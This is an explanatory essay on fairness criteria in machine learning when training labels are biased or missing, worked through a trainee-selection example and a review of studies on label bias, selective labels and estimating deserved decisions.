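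Calibration is no less vulnerable to missing labels. COMPAS passed a calibration test that used arrests as the label, but if the arrest records missed 20 white reoffenders who all had a score of 8, it would fail the same test with actual reoffending as the label.

### A perfect classifier that fails the test

Now suppose the company acquires a classifier that recognizes merit perfectly. It selects all 600 deserving trainees in group A and all 450 in group B, and nobody else. The company can check it only against the ratings, which give these results:

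| Measured against the ratings | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 600 of 600 (100%) | 300 of 300 (100%) |
| False positive rate | 0 of 400 (0%) | 150 of 700 (21%) |
| Share of those selected with a good rating | 600 of 600 (100%) | 300 of 450 (67%) |

The classifier fails equalized odds and predictive parity because the 150 trainees whom supervisors wrongly marked down count as false positives. An auditor who trusted the ratings would conclude that the classifier was too lenient towards group B. The classifier does satisfy equal opportunity, which ignores people with negative labels.

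The standard adjustment for equalized odds would make this classifier worse. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the way to equalize the measured rates with the fewest errors is to leave group B alone and raise group A's false positive rate to 21%. The company would then give places by lottery to about 86 people in group A who didn't merit them.

### When equal opportunity undoes the bias

A company that checked only equal opportunity would have kept the perfect classifier. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove the stronger result that, under certain conditions, an institution that trains on biased labels and imposes equal opportunity on them gets the best classifier it could have learned from correct labels.

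In their model, group A's labels are correct, and group B makes up a share b of the population. The best possible classifier selects the same share of each group and is wrong about a share e of the people in it, because some of what determines merit doesn't show up in the features. Somebody then changes each positive label in group B to a negative one with probability f. If this is the only bias, their condition simplifies to

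2 × b × f × (1 − e) < 1 − 2e

Suppose the groups are the same size, e is 0.2 and f is 0.4. Of every 100 people in group B whom the best classifier would select, 80 merit it but only 48 have a positive label. An algorithm that only minimizes errors on the labels would reject all 100, because that produces 48 apparent errors instead of 52. Under equal opportunity, an algorithm that rejects everyone in group B must also reject everyone in group A, where 80 of every 100 people whom the best classifier would select have a positive label. Rejecting those 100 produces 80 apparent errors instead of 20. Rejecting everyone would therefore avoid 4 errors in group B but add 60 in group A, so the algorithm returns the best classifier. This matches the formula, since 0.32 is less than 0.6. If group B is no more than a third of the population and e is below a quarter, the method works for any f below 1.

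Equalized odds can't be used in this way, because it rules out the best classifier from the start, just as it ruled out the perfect trainee classifier. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a formula that explains why equal opportunity does better. Let q be the share of people with a positive label who really merit it. If labelling errors are random among people in the same group with the same merit, then

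measured TPR = q × true TPR + (1 − q) × true FPR

If supervisors' only errors are marking people down, everyone with a good rating deserves it, so q, the share of good ratings that are deserved, is 1 and the measured true positive rate equals the real one. But suppose favouritism made a tenth of group A's good ratings undeserved. If the classifier's real true positive rate for group A were 0.8 and its real false positive rate 0.2, the measured true positive rate would be 0.74. A company that raised group A's measured rate to match a rate of 0.8 in group B would then favour group A.

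Sharma and Deshpande also prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original model. They extend the result to cases where some people are harder to classify than others, and to any family of classifiers whose most accurate member satisfies equal opportunity and is robust in a sense they define.

Equalized odds is more useful when deserving members of group B are missing from the records rather than mislabelled. If the company lost the files of half of group B's successful trainees at random, a classifier would still select the same proportion of those who remained. The false positive rate wouldn't change either, because it doesn't count successful trainees. Blum and Stangl show that equalized odds then recovers the best classifier under the same condition as equal opportunity. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) uses this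 result as a case study for software that adds a known bias to data and tests whether a fairness method corrects for it.

These proofs assume unlimited data, equal base rates and random labelling errors. The argument depends on equal base rates. In the trainee example, 60% of group A and 45% of group B merited a place. With a gap like that, the best classifier will usually have unequal true positive rates unless it is perfect, so equal opportunity would exclude it even if every label were correct. Blum and Stangl accept that base rates may differ in some settings, but they argue that for some crimes, different groups offend at similar rates and police arrest them at very different rates.

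The same assumption affects another method they analyse, which gives group B's positive labels extra weight until the two groups' base rates match. The company would have to count each good rating in group B 3.5 times, and would then train its classifier as if 60% of group B merited a place, when only 45% do.

That errors are random is probably the harder assumption to accept. People who mark others down unfairly often do so because of an accent, a school or an address. If those facts also appear on the application form, a classifier can learn to reject the same people, and the 60% result from the trainee example occurs again.

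### Experiments with labels changed on purpose

To see how much damage biased labels do in practice, Ceccon and colleagues altered the training data in seven real datasets. In some runs, they changed positive labels in the disadvantaged group to negative ones. In others, they removed members of that group, whatever their labels. They then tested each model on data they had not altered. The table gives the average amount by which the advantaged group's true positive rate exceeded the disadvantaged group's:

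| What the model predicts, and the groups compared | Data unaltered | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed | Whole group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| High income, married and unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| No reoffending (COMPAS data), by race | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Low violent crime in a community, by race | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
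| Employment, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Good credit risk, over 25 and younger | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Disease on a chest X-ray, men and women | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Skin condition, light and dark skin | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Changing a fifth of women's positive labels in the income data widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the training data. Removing the disadvantaged group widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight comparisons. In six of the eight, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap than keeping it with a fifth of the labels wrong, though several of those differences were tiny. This is consistent with the theorem about missing records, because Blum and Stangl remove only deserving people, which makes the group look less deserving than it is, whereas removing people regardless of their labels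 doesn't change the group's base rate.

In the COMPAS and employment data, changing the labels barely changed the gap between groups. Ceccon and colleagues attribute this to how much the other features reveal about a person's group. They trained a second model to predict group membership and tested it on pairs with one member from each group. It ranked a man and a woman correctly about 93% of the time in the income data, but it ranked people by race correctly only about 69% of the time in the COMPAS data and 68% in the employment data. When a model can't tell the groups apart, wrong labels affect its predictions for both. In the employment data, the true positive rate fell for both groups, so the gap stayed small even though the model missed more people in each. A small gap therefore doesn't show that biased labels did no harm.

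*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied the same problem with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as correct, then created biased versions by raising men's scores and lowering women's by up to 2.5 points on average, with some random variation. They trained models on the biased scores and admitted the top 20% of applicants by predicted score. The models didn't receive applicants' gender, but they used text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document.

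As the bias grew, the share of women among those admitted fell to almost zero, and the average original score of the admitted class also fell. A model could identify gender almost perfectly from the embeddings. Under the strongest bias, the paper's formula would give an application about 3.9 more points if it appeared to come from a man. Removing names, pronouns and similar clues helped only partly. Given one application from a man and one from a woman, a model could still tell which was which 81% of the time.

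Isley and colleagues then replaced the embeddings with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as coursework and work experience, and had a language model score every application on each. Models that used only these measures showed almost no preference for men or women when the researchers changed an applicant's apparent gender. The classes they selected were also the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores. The study didn't measure equalized odds, but one of its findings matters for any test against recorded labels. The models with text embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than the models with relevant measures but predicted the original scores less accurately, so a university that had only the biased scores would have chosen the wrong model.

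When labels are biased, the measured gap between groups can shrink while the real gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) compares accuracy across groups for models that mark out part of a picture, such as a face. As the level of deliberate error in the labels rose from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap measured against those labels narrowed from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the gap measured against correct labels widened from 5.5 to 17.0 points. The gap measured against the biased labels was too large at the first level of error and too small at the second, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct it.

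### Outcomes that nobody observes

Once the trainee company starts to use its classifier, it will receive ratings only for the people it selects. Researchers call these selective labels.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that testing equal opportunity only on people who have labels always gives a measured gap of zero. Everyone with a label got a place, so the measured true positive rate is 100% in every group, however many good applicants the company turned away.

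The company could instead train a second model to predict how the rejected applicants would have done, and count those predictions as labels. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in that model distort the test:

measured TPR = true TPR × (1 − r × d / s)

In this formula, r is the share of the group that the company rejects, and d is the amount by which the second model overestimates the share of rejected people who would succeed. If it underestimates that share, d is negative. The share of the whole group that the company counts as successful after filling in the missing labels is s. The formula holds because the second model affects only how many successful people the company counts in total, not how many it selects.

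Assuming the ratings are correct, the weaker trainee classifier selects 80% of the successful trainees in group A but only 60% in group B. In group B, it selects 180 people who succeed and rejects 680, of whom 120 would have succeeded. If the second model predicts that only 45 of the 680 would have succeeded, the company will count 225 successful people in group B instead of 300 and calculate a true positive rate of 180/225, or 80%. If the second model is right about group A, the company will find no gap between the groups' true positive rates, although the actual gap is 20 percentage points.

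Valdrighi and colleagues simulated lending in which borrowers' credit scores rose when they repaid and fell when they defaulted. Three existing fairness methods, which used only the outcomes of approved borrowers, ended with true equal opportunity gaps between 0.30 and 0.41, compared with 0.38 for a method that maximized profit and ignored fairness. The researchers' own method, which also estimates the missing outcomes, reduced the gap to between 0.03 and 0.05 but earned 18% to 23% less than the profit-maximizing one. It works partly by approving some applicants it would otherwise refuse, to learn whether they repay, which is easier for a lender to accept than for a court deciding whom to release.

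Missing outcomes can also mislead an institution that learns from somebody else's past decisions. Suppose each group has 100 applicants who would repay a loan, 60 with high credit scores and 40 with middling ones. An earlier lender approved all 100 in group A. In group B, it approved the 60 with high scores but only 15 of the others, so its records show only 75 people in that group who repaid. A new lender uses these records to try to approve 80% of the applicants in each group who would repay. In group A, it approves all the high scorers and half of the middling ones. In group B, it approves only the high scorers, because they make up 60 of the 75 in the records, or 80%. It therefore approves 80 of the 100 applicants who would repay in group A, but only 60 of the 100 in group B.

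Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that this can happen whenever earlier decision-makers gave one group less benefit of the doubt. They call the gap that remains residual unfairness. Their main example uses records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched people on the street. They trained a model to predict which searches would find a weapon, then adjusted it to satisfy equalized odds on the recorded stops. In those records, it wrongly targeted 14% of people without a weapon in every racial group. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and precinct, the estimates were:

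| Group | Share of people without a weapon whom the model would target |
|---|---|
| White | 15% |
| Black | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 22% |
| Other | 17% |

Reweighting needs information about the population that isn't in the records. It also assumes that two people with the same recorded features are equally likely to have a positive label, whether or not they are in the records. Kallus and Zhou note that this assumption could fail in lending if the most creditworthy applicants took loans elsewhere. It would fail for police stops if officers noticed signs of a weapon that they didn't write down. The estimates for New York also assume that, within each precinct and race, the people police stopped resembled those they didn't, which seems optimistic. The true gaps could be larger or smaller.

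### What injected bias can show about real records

Researchers who alter labels know which ones are wrong, so they can measure a model's performance against both the original and the altered labels. Their experiments are good evidence that a certain kind of bias can have a certain effect, and they can rule out remedies that fail even under favourable conditions. But the experiments can't show how much bias the original labels contained. Ceccon and colleagues call their test data "unbiased" only in the sense that they added no further bias. In COMPAS, the labels they left unchanged still record arrests rather than offences. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the admissions scores they treated as correct may also contain some bias.

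The results also depend on the form of the bias. Ceccon and colleagues changed labels at random within a group, which is when a test of equal opportunity is most reliable. Isley and colleagues tried a second kind of bias, which rewarded applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. Their relevant measures included an applicant's subject, so the model learned the unjustified reward, and the quality of the admitted class fell as the reward grew.

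An institution that wants to correct its labels needs to know how often they are wrong. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) lets developers write their assumptions about label errors as explicit rules, for example that a bank wrongly refuses 10% of reliable applicants from poor neighbourhoods. Training then takes these rules into account. But the error rates have to come from knowledge of the field or from a sample of people who have both a biased label and a correct one. If an algorithm learns the error rates and the classifier together from biased labels alone, many different combinations fit the data equally well. In the trainee example, the ratings fit equally well whether 300 or 450 people in the group merited a place.

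Without such a sample, an auditor can still calculate how much error would overturn a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues did this for a risk score they built from Pennsylvania sentencing records, which appeared to overestimate the risk that white offenders posed. If police had failed to arrest 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of the total, the score could have been calibrated for both races. Researchers would need other evidence, such as surveys of self-reported offences, to find out whether police missed that many. The trainee company could ask somebody who doesn't know the trainees' groups to reassess a sample of their work.

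## Fairness criteria built on the justifying grounds

The trainee company can reassess old work only if it kept the work. Institutions with nothing to reassess can still use criteria that refer to the grounds for a decision instead of the recorded label, but they have to replace the missing facts with an assumption. The assumption may be about how much the groups really differ, which features may legitimately affect the decision, or how past decision-makers went wrong.

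### Beliefs about the records

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, start from what an institution believes about its labels. They take two extreme beliefs from Sorelle Friedler and colleagues. "We're all equal" is the belief that the groups don't differ in the trait that matters for the decision, whatever the labels show. "What you see is what you get" is the belief that the labels record that trait correctly.

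They say that a classifier amplifies disparity when

gap in selection rates > gap in the relevant trait

In the trainee scheme, the relevant trait is meriting a place. The classifier selects 56% of group A and 38% of group B, a gap of 18 points. If the ratings are correct, 60% of group A and 30% of group B merit a place, so the classifier doesn't amplify the 30-point gap in merit. If supervisors marked down a third of the deserving trainees in group B, the true figures are 60% and 45%, and the classifier amplifies the 15-point gap. In both cases, its error rates measured against the ratings are equal across the groups.

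Yeom and Tschantz consider a criterion suited to a belief if, whenever the belief is true, a perfect classifier would meet the criterion and any classifier that meets it avoids amplification.

| Criterion | If the groups are equally deserving but their labels differ | If the labels are correct and base rates differ |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Rules out amplification; a perfect classifier passes | Rules out amplification; a perfect classifier fails |
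| Equalized odds | Allows amplification | Rules out amplification; a perfect classifier passes |
| Predictive parity | Allows amplification | Allows amplification |
| Calibration | Allows amplification once somebody applies a threshold | Allows amplification once somebody applies a threshold |

Predictive parity does badly here even with correct labels. Suppose the company selects 800 people from group A, 560 of them successful, and 200 from group B, 140 of them successful. In each group, 70% of those selected and 20% of those rejected would succeed, so the company satisfies predictive parity for both selections and rejections. But the gap in selection rates is 60 points, twice the gap in ratings. Yeom and Tschantz prove that this gap can be arbitrarily close to 100 points.

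Calibration is stricter, but applying a threshold to calibrated scores can still produce very different selection rates. Suppose about half of each group would succeed. Everyone in group A scores 0.50, while in group B 98% score 0.51 and the other 2% score 0. These scores are calibrated and average about 0.50 in both groups, but a threshold between 0.50 and 0.51 selects 98% of group B and nobody from group A. This counts against calibration only for someone who already thinks that unexplained gaps in selection rates are a problem, and Long and Hedden would deny that they are.

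Yeom and Tschantz say that avoiding amplification is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. If half of each group merit a place, a classifier that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other still selects half of each group, so it passes the test. Passing may also be unnecessary, since an institution that wants to make up for past wrongs may have good reason to favour the group that suffered them. The definition also limits only the size of the gap between selection rates, not which group the gap favours. If 60% of group A and 45% of group B merit a place, a company that selects 45% of group A and 60% of group B passes.

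Neither extreme belief is likely to be true, so Yeom and Tschantz add a scale between them. Their parameter α is the gap in the relevant trait divided by the gap in the labels. A classifier passes their test if its gap in selection rates is at most α times the gap in the labels. This test is equivalent to demographic parity when α is 0 and is a weaker condition than equalized odds when α is 1.

If supervisors marked down a third of group B's deserving trainees, α is 15/30, or 0.5, and the test allows a gap of 15 points. A company that guessed 0.8 would allow a gap of 24 points and could amplify the disparity. A company that guessed 0 would have to select equal shares, which would limit any classifier's accuracy to 92.5%, averaged over the two groups. The test's weakness is that an institution that distrusts its labels usually doesn't know α. Like demographic parity, the test also permits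 careless selection within a group.

### When demographic parity is morally justified

Believing that labels are biased isn't enough to decide whether equal selection rates would be fair. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish two ways groups with the same innate potential can come to look different. Measurement bias makes one group's abilities look worse than they are. "Life's bias" covers circumstances, such as schools and family income, that affect how far people develop their potential.

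They illustrate both biases with a lending example from Reuben Binns, in which women have a worse repayment record than men. Lenders may have given men more time to pay, which would be measurement bias. Or women may be single parents more often, and so find it harder to repay, which would be life's bias. One can object to both on the ground that people aren't responsible for other people's mistakes about them or for the circumstances they grew up in.

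Not all of life's bias is unjust, though. Some philosophers think it is not unjust for parents to read bedtime stories to their children, even if this is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage. Hertweck and colleagues therefore arrive at the rule that an institution should impose demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has produced the difference between them. They then reject both directions of the rule, giving a counterexample to each.

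In the first example, every child has the same innate risk of a painful, life-shortening disorder, but pollution during pregnancy raises it. Because of discrimination, mothers in one group can't afford to move away from chemical factories. A treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and doctors have a test that predicts perfectly which children need it. Children in the polluted areas get the treatment more often, which violates demographic parity. Yet nobody has any reason to want a different decision, because equalizing the rates would mean withholding the treatment from children who need it or giving migraines to children who don't.

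The second example is about drones that rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other mostly in the suburbs. Sending the drones wherever they will save the most lives makes people in the city group ten times as likely to survive as people in the other group. Everyone needs rescue equally, so Hertweck and colleagues think fairness favours equal chances, even if nobody lives where they do because of injustice. They admit that this example is less conclusive than the first, and that rescuers should balance equal chances against the number of lives saved.

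In both examples, people's current needs seem to matter more than how the groups came to differ. Only some children need the treatment, whereas everyone in the flood needs a drone. Fair equality of chances, with need as the justifier, leads to the same conclusions. The history of a gap is still relevant when it affects who has a claim, as it may when a company decides what applicants deserve.

Weerts and colleagues extend the framework by considering the value of a decision to the person who receives it. Equal selection rates distribute the benefit equally if every applicant would benefit from an interview, but not if the benefit depends on a person's actual condition, as with a treatment that has severe side effects. Weerts and colleagues also rule out error rates as a test of fairness under measurement bias. The institution then has to make an explicit assumption about the true distribution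 of the trait. Demographic parity depends on assuming equal base rates, which is only one possibility.

### Allowing only disparities from approved features

Demographic parity treats every gap in selection rates alike, including gaps that come from a real requirement of the job. In *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) aim to separate those gaps from the rest. They draw on American employment law, which can excuse a disparity if the practice behind it is necessary to the business. An institution first lists its "critical" features, such as weightlifting ability for firefighters. Disparities that come from those features are exempt, and other features may be used to improve the predictions only if they add no further disparity.

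Dutta and colleagues use a hiring example to show why equalized odds can't do this. In a simplified version, an employer gives applicants for a programming job a coding test, which is critical, and an aptitude test, which isn't. Half of each sex score 1 on the coding test and the rest score 0. The aptitude test gives one point for knowledge, which half of each sex have regardless of coding skill, but its bias gives every man an extra point. The employer has always hired everyone whose scores total at least 2.

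| Coding score | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| All applicants | 75% | 25% |

A classifier that perfectly copies these records satisfies equalized odds but preserves the full advantage that the biased test gave to men. Comparing men and women with the same coding score reveals this advantage. If the coding test had given men the extra point instead, that comparison would have shown no gap, and the disparity would have been exempt.

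But the comparison can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the coding test gives every man an extra point, but the employer ignores it and judges applicants by samples of their code, which reveal their ability. Among applicants who score 1 on the test, the women can code and the men cannot. The employer hires the women and rejects the men, so hiring rates differ between men and women with the same test score even though sex did not influence any decision.

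Comparing overall rates can miss unfair treatment. If an employer shows a job advertisement to men with high coding scores and women with low ones, half of each sex may see it, but the women it would suit will not.

Dutta and colleagues therefore use a causal model, which specifies how sex and other factors affect each feature and the decision. They list six conditions for a good measure of non-exempt disparity. For example, it should be zero when sex has no causal influence on the decision, and it should never rise when the institution approves another feature. They construct a measure that meets all six and prove that no measure calculated from the data alone can. An institution without the true causal model has to use an approximation. One of these never indicates non-exempt disparity where there is none, but it misses cases like the job advertisement.

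This approach could help the trainee company even if it doesn't know which ratings are wrong. If supervisors marked down people from one neighbourhood and the classifier learned to use addresses, the company could leave addresses off its approved list and measure the disparity caused by using them.

The score then depends on the list of approved features, which Dutta and colleagues assume is known. An employer that approves every feature gets a score of zero by definition. If a coding test is unfair to women and the employer approves it, the unfairness becomes exempt as well. Courts can limit what employers approve. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the US Supreme Court held that certain aptitude tests were not related to the jobs. But a court can only review a list after someone challenges it, and a causal model can't show which features belong on it.

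### Estimating the deserved decision

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, try to estimate the justifier itself. They suppose that each person deserves a certain decision because of their actions, efforts or abilities. Nobody observes this "desert decision", and the recorded decision may differ from it. They make three assumptions:

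1. Among people with the same relevant characteristics, group membership makes no difference to what they deserve.
2. Unfairness goes in only one direction. Decision-makers may refuse deserving members of the disadvantaged group or accept undeserving members of the advantaged group, but they never do the opposite.
3. The records contain a further fact about each person that helps predict what the person deserves but doesn't affect how often decision-makers depart from it.

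A new version of the trainee scheme shows how these assumptions work together. Suppose supervisors may now have favoured group A as well as marking down group B, and that the further fact is whether a trainee already had a certificate. The company can observe only the shares rated successful:

| | Group A rated successful | Group B rated successful |
|---|---|---|
| With a certificate | 80% | 50% |
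| Without a certificate | 44% | 20% |

Let d be the share of trainees who deserve a good rating, which may differ between trainees with and without a certificate but, by the first assumption, not between groups. Let f be the share of deserving trainees in group B whom supervisors marked down, and g the share of undeserving trainees in group A whom they passed. The other two assumptions then give

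share rated successful in group B = d × (1 − f)

share rated unsuccessful in group A = (1 − d) × (1 − g)

Since f is the same with or without a certificate, it cancels when the company divides one group B figure by the other. Deserving trainees must be 50/20, or 2.5, times as common among those with a certificate as among those without one. Similarly, g cancels in group A, so undeserving trainees must be 20/56, or about 0.36, times as common among those with a certificate. Both ratios hold only if 75% of trainees with a certificate and 30% of those without one deserve a good rating. Supervisors therefore marked down a third of the deserving trainees in group B and passed a fifth of the undeserving ones in group A.

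Zhang and colleagues prove that this works in general, with separate calculations for people who differ in other relevant ways. The method gives each person a score, the estimated chance that someone with those characteristics deserves a favourable decision. The score doesn't use group membership, and if the assumptions hold, it is calibrated against what people deserve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and fairness no longer conflict, which is true if fairness means treating people with the same relevant characteristics alike. But decisions based on the score can still have unequal error rates, even measured against what people deserve, if one group has more borderline cases. People could therefore still disagree about whether such gaps matter, even with a perfect substitute for the label.

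They tested the method on simulated data, where they knew what each person deserved. They measured performance by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome than to a randomly chosen person with a negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With 4,000 people in each simulated dataset, the results were:

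| Model | AUC for the deserved decision | AUC for the recorded decision |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved-decision method | 0.820 | 0.606 |
| Unconstrained model | 0.603 | 0.772 |
| Model without the protected attribute | 0.766 | 0.628 |
| Model constrained so that group has no average causal effect | 0.735 | 0.628 |
| Earlier method that reweights biased labels | 0.795 | 0.676 |

An institution that tested these models only against its records would choose the one that is worst at identifying deserving people. Isley and colleagues found the same problem with biased admissions scores. But leaving out the protected attribute achieved about three quarters of the improvement over the unconstrained model. The simulated data also met all three assumptions. When Zhang and colleagues made a tenth of the decisions covered by the second assumption violate it, their method still ranked people best, with an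 AUC of 0.803. Its estimate of how many decisions were unfair became less reliable, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true figure in only 84% of simulations.

### The résumé experiment

Zhang and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004), who answered job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a black-sounding or white-sounding name and recorded whether the employer called back. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names.

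Zhang and colleagues used the quality of the résumé, which the experimenters had designed to be high or low, as their further fact. They estimate that 1.6% of the employers' decisions, about 78 of the 4,870, were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.85% to 2.36%).

This figure follows from the gap in callbacks. Because the experimenters assigned names at random, both sets of applicants deserved callbacks equally often on average. If employers' mistakes only hurt black applicants or helped white ones, the 3.2-point gap is the sum of the two error rates. Each rate applies to half the résumés, so the overall share of wrong decisions would be about 1.6%. The estimate depends on this assumption, and it could be too low if employers also made mistakes that cancelled out in the averages.

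Résumé quality also lets Zhang and colleagues separate discrimination against black applicants from favouritism towards white ones. They found mostly discrimination. For most résumés, the estimated chance that an employer would refuse a deserving black applicant was close to zero, but for a cluster of 100 to 200 it was around 60%, and almost all of these were applications to be a sales representative. These estimates are more useful to an investigator than a single average because they show where the discrimination was concentrated.

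It depends on the third assumption, which is harder to accept here than it looks. Zhang and colleagues argue that the experimenters' quality grade couldn't have affected how employers discriminated, because employers never saw it. But the grade can help predict what applicants deserve only if it reflects information that the other recorded variables miss. If employers could see that information on the résumé, it might also have affected how they treated black applicants.

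The reanalysis also compared which résumés different models would select for callbacks. Of the résumés with black-sounding names that the new method would select, the unconstrained model would reject 65%, and the model without the protected attribute would reject 34%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other models may be rejecting deserving applicants. But with real résumés, nobody knows who deserved a callback, so the comparison shows only that the models select different résumés.

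### Whether anyone can know the grounds

Zhang and colleagues expect some readers to call the deserved decision metaphysical or unverifiable. They answer that the idea leads to useful methods, which is a rather weak defence if the methods can't be checked. A better reply is that recorded labels have the same problem, since nobody can verify from the labels alone that they match the justifier. Baumann likewise notes that which bias a dataset contains may depend on one's moral outlook and on assumptions about how the data arose.

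The data can sometimes show that the assumptions are false. If all three hold, then among otherwise similar people the advantaged group must do at least as well as the disadvantaged one. The further fact must also make a difference in both groups, and in the same direction. The trainee figures with certificates meet these conditions. But they would be the same if every rating in group A were correct and supervisors had marked down 37.5% of group B's deserving trainees with a certificate and 55% of those without one. Then 80% of trainees with a certificate and 44% of those without one would deserve a good rating, instead of 75% and 30%. The company could not find out which account was true by analyzing the ratings further.

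The company can do a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result for different violations of an assumption. Suppose supervisors gave undeserved good ratings to 2% of the undeserving trainees in group B, which the second assumption forbids. The method's estimate for trainees without a certificate would then be about 32% instead of the correct 30%. Zhang and colleagues give formulas for violations of each assumption and report that their résumé results change little under mild or moderate violations but can change substantially under severe ones. An institution would still need other evidence, such as interviews with supervisors, about how large the violations are likely to be, as with Fogliato and colleagues' calculation about missed arrests.

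Even if its assumptions are correct, the method may not identify what people deserve. It removes differences in treatment between groups but otherwise keeps the decision-makers' standard. If employers reject good applicants of every race because of a typing error, the method will classify those rejections as deserved. Zhang and colleagues concede part of this, noting that a coin toss satisfies their first assumption but can't represent desert.

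### Who decides what counts as merit

The first assumption also requires somebody to choose the "relevant characteristics". If the trainee company counts unpaid internships among them, applicants who couldn't afford to work for nothing will appear to deserve less. This choice serves the same purpose as Dutta and colleagues' list of approved features. Loi and colleagues' test for evidence that depends on injustice could help exclude some characteristics, such as ZIP codes, but would allow others that themselves result from injustice.

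*Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) summarizes a broader objection from Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe, that fairness among people of equal merit can reinforce existing inequality if a decision-maker's own objective defines merit. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) reports a similar criticism of university admissions, that using test scores as the main measure of academic merit can systematically disadvantage students with fewer resources. Kasy and Abebe would ask instead how an algorithm changes inequality and who has the power to choose its objective.

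The danger this objection raises is real, but an employer that uses recorded labels also relies on a definition of merit, usually one that nobody wrote down. A written list of approved features is easier to challenge. An applicant can argue that internships shouldn't count, but can't easily dispute a supervisor's rating whose grounds are unknown. The objection is stronger against a company that keeps its list secret or treats the choice of features as a technical matter.

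Kasy and Abebe's questions also can't always replace an account of merit or need. A hospital could reduce inequality by giving more places on a care programme to a poorer group, but it would still have to decide which members of that group should get them.

Hertweck and colleagues recommend discussing the moral reasons for a criterion before calculating anything. This discussion may involve consulting the people affected and finding a compromise. They expect few cases in which everyone agrees, but people who disagree about theory may still agree about a case. Hertweck and colleagues observe that Rawls's theory and luck egalitarianism (the view that inequalities are unjust when people aren't responsible for them) differ about whether natural talent justifies higher rewards, yet both imply that American society is very unjust.

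*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018) surveyed public attitudes to three definitions of fairness, one of which requires selecting people in proportion to their merit, and *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviews the many studies of this kind. Such surveys can show whether people want merit to count, but the majority may be wrong, and an employer would still have to decide what merit consists of in a particular job.

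Deliberation among those affected would suit that task better, because participants can hear why someone objects to a feature and change their minds. The trainee company could ask trainees and supervisors from both groups to agree on a list of relevant characteristics before anyone sees how each possible list would affect selection rates. Group B might still be outvoted, so the company would need to decide how much weight to give Group B's objections.
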